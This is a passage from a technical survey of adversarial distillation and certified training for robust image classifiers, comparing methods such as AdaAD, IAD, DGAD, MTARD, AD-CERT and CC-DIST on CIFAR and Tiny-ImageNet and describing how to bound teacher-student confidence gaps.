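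The same arithmetic suggests softening an overconfident teacher's targets with a temperature. The temperature would have to apply to the teacher alone, because softening both networks, as standard distillation does, leaves the student with the same probabilities to match. Softening only the teacher would train the student to match a less confident network, so anyone comparing the two should first apply the same temperature to the deployed teacher.

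The criterion predicts robust accuracy, but no one has tested whether it also predicts a small confidence gap. It may, because a student can match an uncertain output on a hard image without memorizing anything. If the teacher is fixed and its outputs have low entropy, the saved images are worth checking for large gaps, because the student has to be confident on them for reasons it cannot learn.

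## Weighing clean accuracy, robustness and faithfulness

Even with a well-chosen teacher, an engineer has to decide how to weight each term in the loss. A student that copied a good teacher perfectly would do well on clean accuracy, robust accuracy and faithfulness, but a smaller student can't do this, so these weights determine which of the three suffers most.

### Where the aims conflict

A faithful student copies its teacher's mistakes. Lee and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 teacher called LTD, which has 85.21% clean accuracy and 56.94% accuracy under AutoAttack. A perfect copy would misclassify the same 15% of clean test images, and AutoAttack would make it misclassify another 28%.

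A student that is more accurate than its teacher must disagree with it on some images. If the student's clean accuracy is three percentage points higher, the two networks predict different classes on at least 3% of clean images. On each of those images, the confidence gap is at least half the difference between the teacher's confidence in its own prediction and its confidence in the student's.

Hard labels cause this kind of disagreement. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, varied the weights of three terms while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One term matches the true label on the clean image, one matches the student's perturbed output to its own clean output, as in TRADES, and one matches the teacher. The term for the student's own output had a weight of 6 wherever they used it, and the other two had a weight of 1:

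| Terms in the loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher only | 83.13% | 51.36% |
| Teacher and true label | 85.94% | 48.58% |
| Teacher and own clean output | 74.95% | 55.89% |
| All three | 79.73% | 54.07% |
| True label and own clean output (TRADES) | 81.26% | 52.98% |

Adding the true label raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered accuracy under attack by the same amount. The teacher's clean accuracy was 83.06%, so the student in the second row predicts a different class from its teacher on at least 2.9% of clean images. The term for the student's own output lowered clean accuracy and raised accuracy under attack, but it doesn't help faithfulness either, because it doesn't depend on the teacher.

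### Four methods under one protocol

Published results for the same method often differ by several points because of the teacher and the training schedule. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with one teacher for all the distillation methods, keeping each method's recommended settings:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.46% | 47.09% |
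| ARD | 85.04% | 49.49% |
| RSLAD | 83.59% | 52.13% |
| AdaAD | 84.74% | 52.79% |
| LTD teacher | 85.21% | 56.94% |

All three distillation methods beat TRADES on both clean accuracy and robustness. ARD nearly matches the teacher's clean accuracy but is the least robust of the three. AdaAD's clean accuracy is 0.3 points lower than ARD's, but its robustness is 3.3 points higher. AdaAD leads RSLAD under AutoAttack by only 0.7 points, compared with 2.7 in Huang and colleagues' experiment with their more robust teacher.

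Every student is at least four points less robust than the teacher, so a more faithful student could also be more robust. The same paper's CIFAR-100 results with an LTD teacher fit this. The average distance between student and teacher outputs under random noise was 0.182 for ARD, 0.169 for RSLAD and 0.135 for AdaAD. AutoAttack accuracy rose as this distance fell, from 25.74% for ARD to 26.94% for RSLAD and 27.81% for AdaAD. Faithfulness and robustness conflict mainly when the student is already about as robust as its teacher, which is common when the two have the same architecture.

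### Moving weight to clean images

Both of AdaAD's terms pull the student towards the teacher, so a perfect copy would satisfy both. However, the weights add up to one, and a small student that fits clean images better has less capacity left for perturbed ones. Lee and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the weight on the perturbed term, on CIFAR-100 with the BDM-AT teacher:

| $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
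|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 64.43% | 27.82% |
| 0.75 | 64.98% | 27.42% |
| 0.50 | 65.44% | 27.24% |
| 0.25 | 66.48% | 25.51% |

Elsewhere the paper reports 28.06% for $\alpha=1$, so differences of a quarter of a point mean little. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and reduced robustness by 0.6 points. Lowering it again to 0.25 raised clean accuracy by another 1.0 point but reduced robustness by 1.7 points, nearly three times the earlier drop.

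The sweep measured how similarly the student and teacher respond to small changes in the image, using the cosine of the angle between their input gradients. This cosine fell from 0.568 at $\alpha=1$ to 0.526 at $\alpha=0.25$, which suggests that the student with more weight on clean images follows its teacher less closely under perturbation. The sweep did not measure the confidence gap.

Adding a term that matches the input gradients raised AutoAttack accuracy to 30.32% with no loss of clean accuracy, so the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is not fixed.

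### Relying less on the teacher where it is wrong

Some methods deliberately depart from the teacher. Zhu and colleagues noticed that a teacher's accuracy on images perturbed against its student falls as training proceeds, because the student becomes harder to fool and the perturbations have to be stronger. In their method, the student should follow the teacher when the teacher is right on both the clean and the perturbed image, follow it in part when it is right only on the clean image, and rely on its own output on the clean image when the teacher is wrong on both.

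They dismiss a fourth case, in which the teacher is wrong on the clean image and right on the perturbed one, arguing that an attack can only make a wrong prediction worse. But the attack targets the student, so it could accidentally correct the teacher's prediction.

Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) replaces these cases with a continuous weight. For each training image, its simpler version works as follows:

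1. Search for $x'$ with a PGD attack on the student, using the true label.
2. Run the teacher on $x'$ and read off $p_y(x')$, its probability for the correct class.
3. Compute the trust weight $a = p_y(x')^{\beta}$, with $\beta = 0.1$.
4. Update the student to reduce $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(q(x)\,\|\,q(x'))$.

An untrained student's own output is useless as a target, so $a$ stays at 1 for the first 60 of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

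With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trust weight falls slowly:

| Teacher's probability for the correct class at $x'$ | Weight on the student's own output, $\beta=0.1$ | Weight on the student's own output, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

In this version, the teacher's term always has a weight of 1. Even where the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, its clean output has almost three times the weight of the student's own. Zhu and colleagues also tried multiplying the teacher's term by $a$. Clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 83.33%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 52.14% to 51.77%.

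In two comparisons, IAD was slightly more robust than ARD but less accurate on clean images. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from ARD's 48.05% to 48.66% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.13% to 82.09%. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, IAD reached 50.09% under AutoAttack, about 0.6 points above ARD, and 84.33% on clean images, somewhat below ARD.

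Increasing the weight on the student's own output improves accuracy more under PGD than under other attacks. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 increased PGD accuracy from 51.49% to 52.64%, but AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 48.26% to 48.61%, with no steady trend in between. Replacing $1-a$ with a fixed weight of 4 raised PGD accuracy by 3.6 points, to 55.78%, and cut clean accuracy to 77.34%. The gain was only about half a point under the C&W attack, which works on differences between logits. Much of the gain in PGD accuracy may therefore come from PGD failing to find perturbations that still fool the student.

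IAD is a poor fit for someone who wants a faithful student. Both targets in the simpler version are clean outputs, and the teacher's perturbed output only sets the weight.

### Correcting the teacher's answers

*Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (Park and Min, 2024) goes further by changing the teacher's outputs. Its method, DGAD, modifies AdaAD in three ways.

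DGAD first splits each batch by whether the teacher classifies the clean image correctly. It applies AdaAD's search and perturbed-target loss to the correctly classified images, and only a clean-image loss to the others. Wherever the teacher's answer is wrong, it swaps the teacher's probabilities for the predicted class and the correct class. A final term penalizes the distance between the student's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions of every image.

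Suppose the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and the second class is correct. Swapping the first two probabilities makes the student's target 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. A student that fits this target exactly has a confidence gap of 0.20 on that image. If the teacher instead gives 0.95 to the wrong class and 0.03 to the correct one, the gap is 0.92. Swapping therefore creates the largest gaps where the teacher is most confident in a wrong answer.

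Park and Min tested the parts with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdaAD | 86.75% | 50.06% |
| With the split | 86.92% | 50.82% |
| With the split and all swaps | 87.53% | 50.33% |
| With the split, all swaps and the consistency term | 87.58% | 50.63% |

The split produced all of the robustness gain. The swaps raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points but reduced that gain somewhat, much as hard labels do. Mixing the true label into the teacher's output worked equally well, with 87.59% clean accuracy and 50.64% robust accuracy. The finished student is slightly more accurate on clean images than its teacher, which reaches 87.20%.

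With a ResNet-18 student and a WideResNet-34-20 teacher on CIFAR-10, Park and Min report 52.34% accuracy under AutoAttack for DGAD and 51.37% for AdaAD. On CIFAR-100, they report 27.66% and 26.74%. Lee and colleagues trained AdaAD students with the same two teachers and got 52.47% and 27.81%, slightly above DGAD on both datasets, so DGAD's advantage with ResNet-18 may come from a weak AdaAD baseline. DGAD's reported advantage was much larger with the smaller MobileNetV2 student and the WideResNet-34-20 teacher (51.10% compared with 47.66%), and clean accuracy also rose by 1.5 points.

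### Learning from two teachers

An ordinary teacher is usually far more accurate on clean images than a robust one, so several methods use both. The robust teacher supplies the target on perturbed images, and the ordinary teacher supplies it on clean images. Zhao, Yu and colleagues, in *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, introduced this scheme as MTARD in 2022. With $p^{c}$ for the ordinary ("clean") teacher and $p^{r}$ for the robust one, the loss is

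$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTARD}} = w_c\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{c}(x)\,\|\,q(x)) + w_r\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{r}(x')\,\|\,q(x')), \qquad w_c + w_r = 1.$$

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary teacher, a ResNet-56, has 93.18% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD attack. The robust teacher, a WideResNet-34-10, has 84.91% clean accuracy and 55.30% accuracy under one PGD attack.

MTARD adjusts the weights during training to prevent either teacher from dominating. At each batch it divides each loss by its value on the first batch, which shows how much of that loss remains. The robust teacher's share of the total is

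$$r = \frac{L_r(t)/L_r(0)}{L_r(t)/L_r(0) + L_c(t)/L_c(0)},$$

and the new weight is $w_r(t) = 0.025\,r + 0.975\,w_r(t-1)$. If the clean loss has fallen to 10% of its first value and the robust loss to 40%, then $r = 0.8$. A weight that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.5075 after one batch and, if the ratio holds, to 0.78 after 100 batches. The rule balances the rates at which the two losses fall, which need not produce the balance of accuracy that an operator wants.

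*Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) presents a later version, B-MTARD, which also adjusts each teacher's temperature. When a teacher's output has lower entropy than the student's, its temperature rises by 0.001, which softens its targets. When the entropy is higher, the temperature falls by the same amount.

The two targets can be hard to reconcile. Suppose the ordinary teacher's confidence in the correct class is 0.99 on a clean image, while the robust teacher's is 0.75 on that image and 0.65 on the perturbed one. A student that fits both targets must drop from 0.99 to 0.65 inside the ball, while the robust teacher drops by only 0.10. The student's largest gap from the robust teacher inside the ball is therefore at least 0.24, the difference on the clean image. The ordinary teacher's confidence may be close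 to zero on the perturbed image, so the student isn't a faithful replacement for that teacher either.

Students trained with two teachers gain clean accuracy. *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* emphasises a combined score for clean and robust accuracy. Its method, MTARD, improved this score by 6.87 points over earlier methods for a MobileNetV2 under Square Attack on CIFAR-10. However, *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) reports that MTARD students are seldom the most robust.

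### Dual teachers and the information bottleneck

A method from July 2026 gives the ordinary teacher much less influence. It builds on information bottleneck distillation (IBD), a one-teacher method named after the principle that a network's internal representation $Z$ should keep what it needs to predict the label $Y$ and discard the rest of the input $X$. Formally, training would maximize

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\,I(X;Z),$$

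where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. These quantities are hard to compute for images, so IBD approximates them. It uses cross-entropy with the teacher's soft labels for the first term, and replaces the second with the squared distance between the two networks' internal features on perturbed images. Learned attention weights determine which teacher layers each student layer should match.

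Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, added an ordinary teacher in two ways. In Double Distillation it supplies only the soft labels for clean images. In Joint Distillation the student also matches its internal features. Perturbed images have a weight of 0.9 and clean images 0.1. The paper compares both with earlier methods:

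| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.51% | 49.75% | 57.37% | 24.94% |
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% | 58.05% | 28.39% |
| B-MTARD | 89.52% | 45.12% | 65.25% | 23.06% |
| IBD | 83.62% | 51.78% | 58.28% | 29.04% |
| Double Distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% | 59.09% | 28.26% |
| Joint Distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% | 59.45% | 28.79% |

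B-MTARD has by far the highest clean accuracy, but it is less robust than TRADES on both datasets. Joint Distillation's clean accuracy is 0.4 points higher than IBD's on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points higher on CIFAR-100, with almost the same robustness. Gains this small could be partly due to chance, and Joint Distillation takes about 1.5 times as long to train.

Takahashi and colleagues also put B-MTARD's automatic balancing into Joint Distillation. Clean accuracy rose from 84.02% to 86.77%, and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.89% to 47.14%. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the balancing itself seems to favour clean accuracy. By contrast, raising the fixed weight on perturbed images from 0.85 to 0.95 changed clean accuracy by less than a percentage point and barely affected AutoAttack accuracy.

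A second teacher suits larger students better. When the student had 21 million parameters, Joint Distillation beat IBD by 1.15 points on clean images and trailed it by 0.16 points under AutoAttack. When the student had one million parameters, the gain on clean images fell to 0.69 points and the loss under AutoAttack grew to 0.74.

Combined scores can hide these differences. Takahashi and colleagues use the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, which penalizes an imbalance between them. B-MTARD has the best harmonic mean on CIFAR-10 (72.07) when robust accuracy is measured under FGSM, a weak one-step attack, but the worst in their comparison (60.00) when it is measured under AutoAttack.

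### Setting the weights

An engineer who mainly needs accuracy should start by estimating what share of inputs attackers will perturb. If one student has $c$ points more clean accuracy than another and $r$ points less robust accuracy, it makes fewer errors overall as long as that share is below $c/(c+r)$. For B-MTARD and Joint Distillation on CIFAR-10, this threshold is $5.50/(5.50+6.77)$, or about 45%. For ARD and AdaAD under Lee and colleagues' protocol, it is only 8%. This calculation assumes that all errors do equal harm, which is often false because an attacker will choose the inputs where an error does the most damage.

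The evidence supports adding a second, ordinary teacher where attacks are rare. If attacks are common enough to matter, lowering AdaAD's $\alpha$ to about 0.5 is a simpler first step, and the CIFAR-100 sweep gives a reason not to go much lower. The clean term can also vary by image. SAAD-C, from *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, concentrates it on images that have little weight in the perturbed term.

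For robustness, the comparisons favour AdaAD or RSLAD with most of the weight on perturbed images and no hard labels. Excluding from the search any images that the teacher misclassifies may help a little. An engineer who adds a term for the student's own output should tune its weight under AutoAttack, since tuning under PGD alone would have led to much larger weights in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

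None of these comparisons measured the confidence gap, so the advice for training a faithful replacement is mostly inference. The structure of the losses suggests using one teacher, with its output on the perturbed input as the target, a temperature of 1 and $\alpha$ at or near 1. If the gap on clean images remains large, the extra term should match the teacher's clean output rather than the true label. Swapped labels, a second teacher and a term for the student's own output all pull the student away from the teacher it is supposed to replace.

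The engineer should also use the gap measured on held-out images to choose $\alpha$ and the stopping point, since the most accurate student may not be the most faithful. If the teacher's mistakes are unacceptable, it is safer to fix the teacher, test it again and then distill from it. Correcting only the student would leave the operator with a network whose confidence no longer matches what was tested on the teacher.

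## Training students whose robustness can be proved

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier proves that no perturbation in the ball changes the answer. It is a stricter measure than accuracy under AutoAttack. Students trained only against attacks usually score close to zero on it, so researchers add a term to the distillation loss that makes the proof easier.

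### Why attack-trained networks are hard to certify

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an attack that missed. The network correctly classified an image of a handwritten 8 even under the worst perturbation PGD found in 200 steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a perturbation that made the network classify the image as a 2.

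Exhaustive searches are slow because of the network's ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the ball, the verifier can treat it as a linear function. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier may have to check both cases. Twenty unstable ReLUs can produce over a million combinations. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to have fewer unstable ReLUs, which made verification 4 to 13 times faster.

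Adversarial distillation does not train the student to be provably robust, since it only lowers the loss at the points the search finds. The robustness of adversarially trained teachers is also hard to prove. Melis and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 teacher with 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 2/255, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, checked a similar teacher on 500 images and certified 1.2% of them. The teachers may well be robust on many of the uncertified images, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

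### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a fast way to bound a network's outputs over the whole ball. It starts with an interval for each pixel and computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, the centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ of the intervals become

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

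Suppose a neuron has inputs 0.5 and 0.3, weights 2 and −3, and bias 0.2, and each input can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The interval for the neuron's value before the ReLU has centre $2(0.5) - 3(0.3) + 0.2 = 0.3$ and half-width $(2+3)(0.1) = 0.5$, so it runs from −0.2 to 0.8. The ReLU is unstable because this interval contains zero. After the ReLU, the value lies between 0 and 0.8.

These bounds are exact for one neuron but become loose in later layers because IBP ignores that neurons share inputs. If the next layer subtracts this neuron's output from that of an identical neuron, the true result is always 0, but IBP gives an interval from −0.8 to 0.8.

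At the last layer, IBP gives a lower bound $\underline z_y$ on the correct class's logit and an upper bound $\bar z_i$ on each other logit. The training loss is the cross-entropy for this worst combination:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i\neq y} \exp(\bar z_i - \underline z_y)\Big)$$

The cross-entropy loss computed from interval bound propagation (IBP) is at least as large as the true worst-case loss in the perturbation ball. If it is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for an image, IBP has proved that the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit throughout the ball, so the network is robust there.

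Training on this loss makes the bounds much tighter. For perturbations within a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues used IBP alone to prove that their network's error was at most 68.44%, and a far slower exact method only lowered this bound to 67.96%. The radius has to start at zero and increase slowly during training. Training with tighter bounding methods gives worse results, apparently because they make the loss harder to optimize.

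The drawback is low clean accuracy. At 2/255, a well-tuned IBP network has 67.49% clean accuracy, about 21 points lower than the adversarially trained teacher mentioned above. Later methods therefore mix IBP with adversarial training and use a stronger verifier after training.

### AD-CERT

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues proposed in June 2026, mixes IBP with adversarial distillation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

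Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the interval bound, which is not what it meant in earlier sections. The first term is the clean-target loss from the section on losses, which amounts to adversarial training with soft labels. AD-CERT is therefore very similar to an earlier method, MTL-IBP, which has the same form but uses hard labels in the first term.

With $\alpha=0$ the loss is pure adversarial distillation, and with $\alpha=1$ it is pure IBP. The best value is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, but only 0.01 at 2/255, and 0.005 on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255. Such small weights can still matter because the interval bounds may be very loose. If the bounds put a wrong class 20 logits ahead of the correct one, the IBP loss is about 20, and a weight of 0.01 adds 0.2 to the total. By comparison, the KL terms in the earlier three-class example were below 0.03.

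On Tiny-ImageNet, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 steadily raised clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the bound had too little influence.

The teacher appears only in the first term, and the IBP term depends only on the student and the true label. The method therefore suits a teacher that is accurate and resists attacks but that no verifier can certify. The verifier examines only the finished student, so a poor teacher can reduce the number of images certified but cannot make a certificate wrong.

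Training and certification work as follows:

1. Train the teacher against PGD and freeze its weights.
2. Train the student for one epoch at a radius of zero. Then increase the radius and $\alpha$ to their final values, over 80 epochs for 2/255 on CIFAR-10 or 120 for 8/255.
3. For each batch, attack the student with PGD, run the teacher on the clean images, propagate intervals through the student and minimize the combined loss.
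4. After training, attack each correctly classified test image with AutoAttack. If the attack fails, try to certify the image with IBP first and then with slower, more precise methods, up to a limit of 1,000 seconds.

The teacher adds only one forward pass per batch to MTL-IBP training. Certification can take much longer than training. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, training took about 7 hours and certification about 73.

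The teacher and student both use CNN7, an architecture with seven convolutional and linear layers. The loss doesn't require them to share an architecture, since it compares only class probabilities. Melis and colleagues chose CNN7 to match earlier work on certified training, and their software library already included most of the teachers. They did not test a student smaller than its teacher, so their results don't show whether AD-CERT is useful for compression.

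In De Palma's experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18 teacher was more accurate than a CNN7 teacher, but its CNN7 student had lower certified accuracy than the CNN7 teacher's student (26.09% compared with 27.40%). The ResNet-18 teacher had trained for only 30 epochs and the CNN7 teacher for 100, so this is weak evidence that the teacher and student should have the same architecture.

### Results on five benchmarks

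Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with published results for earlier methods, including MTL-IBP and De Palma's distillation method, CC-DIST. The radii for MNIST are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and radius | MTL-IBP clean | MTL-IBP certified | CC-DIST clean | CC-DIST certified | AD-CERT clean | AD-CERT certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18% | 98.37% | – | – | 99.25% | 98.53% |
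| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74% | 93.90% | – | – | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 81.55% | 64.60% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 55.13% | 35.52% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% | 27.73% | 43.78% | 27.88% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in all five settings, but only by small margins. On MNIST, it beats the best earlier method, which is not in the table, by one image in 10,000 at the smaller radius and three at the larger. In the other three settings, it leads CC-DIST by 0.3 to 0.5 points but has lower clean accuracy. SortNet, a non-ReLU network designed to limit how fast its outputs can change, is well ahead at 8/255, with 40.39% certified accuracy.

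The benefit of the teacher is also uncertain. Over three runs at 8/255, certified accuracy averaged 35.78% for AD-CERT and 35.05% for MTL-IBP. The reported spread for MTL-IBP was 0.90 points, larger than the 0.73-point difference between the two averages.

Two studies of tuning give further reason for caution. *CTBENCH* (2024), which introduced the library that AD-CERT builds on, found that the advantage of recent methods shrinks considerably when older ones are tuned as carefully. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for each method's best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy instead of comparing single settings. They did not test AD-CERT or CC-DIST. On Tiny-ImageNet, they improved MTL-IBP by about two points on both measures, while AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy over the older MTL-IBP result is less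 than half a point. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they found only marginal progress since the first IBP methods.

Kaulen and colleagues also tested the common practice, which De Palma followed, of tuning on the same images used for the final score. Tuning on separate images always gave worse trade-offs, so published certified accuracies probably overstate what an engineer would get on new data.

### Matching features: CC-DIST

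CC-DIST matches the student's internal features to the teacher's. The features are the values that enter the network's last linear layer. For each one, CC-DIST takes the student's IBP interval and shrinks it towards the value $h_i(x')$ on the attacked image:

$$\underline h_i^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,h_i(x') + \alpha\,\underline h_i, \qquad \bar h_i^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,h_i(x') + \alpha\,\bar h_i$$

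The distillation loss adds up, over all features, the squared distance from the teacher's feature on the clean image to the farther end of the student's shrunken interval. Suppose a student feature is 0.5 on the attacked image, its interval runs from 0 to 2, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The shrunken interval then runs from 0.45 to 0.65. If the teacher's feature is 0.6, the farther end is 0.45, and this feature adds 0.0225 to the loss.

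CC-DIST adds this to CC-IBP, a loss that mixes the attacked logits with their bounds in the same way. Over six runs at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, distillation raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Both gains exceed the uncertainty between runs. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point, but the change in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

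Melis and colleagues then trained AD-CERT and CC-DIST themselves, with the same teacher and settings for both:

| Dataset and radius | CC-DIST clean | CC-DIST certified | AD-CERT clean | AD-CERT certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.04% | 59.80% | 79.21% | 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.32% | 34.55% | 53.49% | 35.60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 43.79% | 23.57% | 41.38% | 27.68% |

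Melis and colleagues' main evidence that matching logits works better than matching features is the 5.40-point difference in the first row. But most of that difference comes from CC-DIST doing worse here than in its original paper, where it reached 64.60%. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the difference, and say the teacher is the main way their setup still differs from the original. They tested four teachers at 8/255, and CC-DIST's certified accuracy varied by only about one point. They did not do this at 2/255, where the discrepancy is largest.

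De Palma found the opposite. A logit-matching version of CC-DIST reached 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 64.60% for feature matching. That version differed from AD-CERT because it applied the KL divergence to a mixture of attacked logits and bounds, at a temperature of 20. Each group got better results with its own method, and whether it is better to match logits or features remains open.

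The two groups agree more on the teacher. Both got their highest certified accuracy with a robust teacher that was given the clean image. Giving AD-CERT's teacher the perturbed image instead lowered certified accuracy at 8/255 from 35.85% to 35.03% and clean accuracy from 53.69% to 51.79%. The same change lowered CC-DIST's certified accuracy by about half a point at each radius. Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered AD-CERT's certified accuracy by half a point at 8/255 and CC-DIST's by two points at 2/255, which left CC-DIST below the result with no teacher.

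### Certified robustness transfer

An earlier method started from a teacher that was already certifiably robust. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) proposed it in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* to avoid repeating compute-intensive robust training each time an engineer changes a network's architecture.

They used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If that class has probability $p_A$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the answer cannot change within a radius of

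$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.32. It limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The certificate holds only with high probability, because the program has to estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ from samples.

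The student receives the same noisy image as the teacher and learns to reduce the Euclidean distance between their probability vectors. Training three CIFAR-10 networks this way took 11.70 hours in total, compared with 96.21 hours using a leading method. The 11.70 hours exclude training the teacher, which took 19 hours. The students' average certified radius was slightly larger than with the leading method. For one student, it was 0.564 instead of 0.538. The approach worked poorly when the teacher had been trained using interval bounds. That teacher's average certified radius was 0.064, and its student's was 0.065.

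This loss is closer to the aim of faithfulness than AD-CERT's, because the student's and teacher's probabilities for any class cannot differ by more than the Euclidean distance. However, it controls that difference only on average and at random points, and Vaishnavi and colleagues did not search for the points where student and teacher disagree most.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate for an AD-CERT or CC-DIST student guarantees that the correct class keeps the highest probability everywhere in the ball around one image, but not that the student's confidence stays near the teacher's. In the first section's two-class table, both networks classified every point of the ball correctly, yet the confidence gap was 0.27. The hospital in that section could trust a certified student's answer on the image but could not reuse the teacher's confidence threshold.

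Certified students can often disagree with their teachers, even on clean images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues' teacher has 73.55% clean accuracy and its AD-CERT student has 53.69%, so the two predict different classes on at least 19.8% of the test images. The IBP term contributes to this disagreement by favouring outputs that are easy to bound over outputs that match the teacher. A certificate of faithfulness would have to bound the difference between the two networks, which requires bounding the teacher's outputs as well.

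## Measuring the gap: attacks from below, certificates from above

A trained student's confidence gap is too hard to compute exactly, but attacks can bound it from below and verifiers from above. An attack finds a point in the perturbation ball where teacher and student differ, and the gap is at least as large as the difference there. A verifier proves an upper bound on the difference across the whole ball.

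### Attacking the difference

To get the lower bound, Lamb and colleagues run PGD on the quantity that defines the gap, the largest difference in probability over all classes. A careful version of the procedure is:

1. Freeze the weights of both networks, but keep computing gradients with respect to the input of each.
2. Start from a random point in the ball.
3. Run both networks on the current point and find the class on which their probabilities differ most.
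4. Compute the gradient of that difference with respect to the pixels, take a step of $2.5\epsilon/K$ in the direction of its sign, and project back into the ball.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $K$ steps are done. Record the difference at every point along the way, and at the clean image, and keep the largest.
6. Start again from several other random points and keep the largest value overall.

Lamb and colleagues use $K=50$, so at a radius of 8/255 each step is 0.4/255. The search can travel 2.5 times the radius, enough to cross the ball. Recording every point matters because the largest difference may lie partway along the path, as it did in the first section's two-class table.

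Step 3 follows whichever class currently differs most, so the search may miss another class where the gap could grow larger. A more thorough attack runs two searches for each class, one raising the teacher's probability above the student's and one doing the opposite. With ten classes, that is 20 searches per image, so it is worth checking on a few hundred images first whether the simple version misses much. The endpoint of a joint KL search, as used in training, is also a good extra starting point.

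Too few attack steps can make a student look better than it is. On one Fashion-MNIST image, Lamb and colleagues' RSLAD student had a measured gap of 0.129 after one step, 0.182 after five and 0.188 after 50. Their faithful-distillation student had a measured gap of 0.188 at every setting. RSLAD therefore looked more faithful on this image until the longest attack, where its gap was larger by 0.0005. The ranking also changed with the number of steps on the other two images they show.

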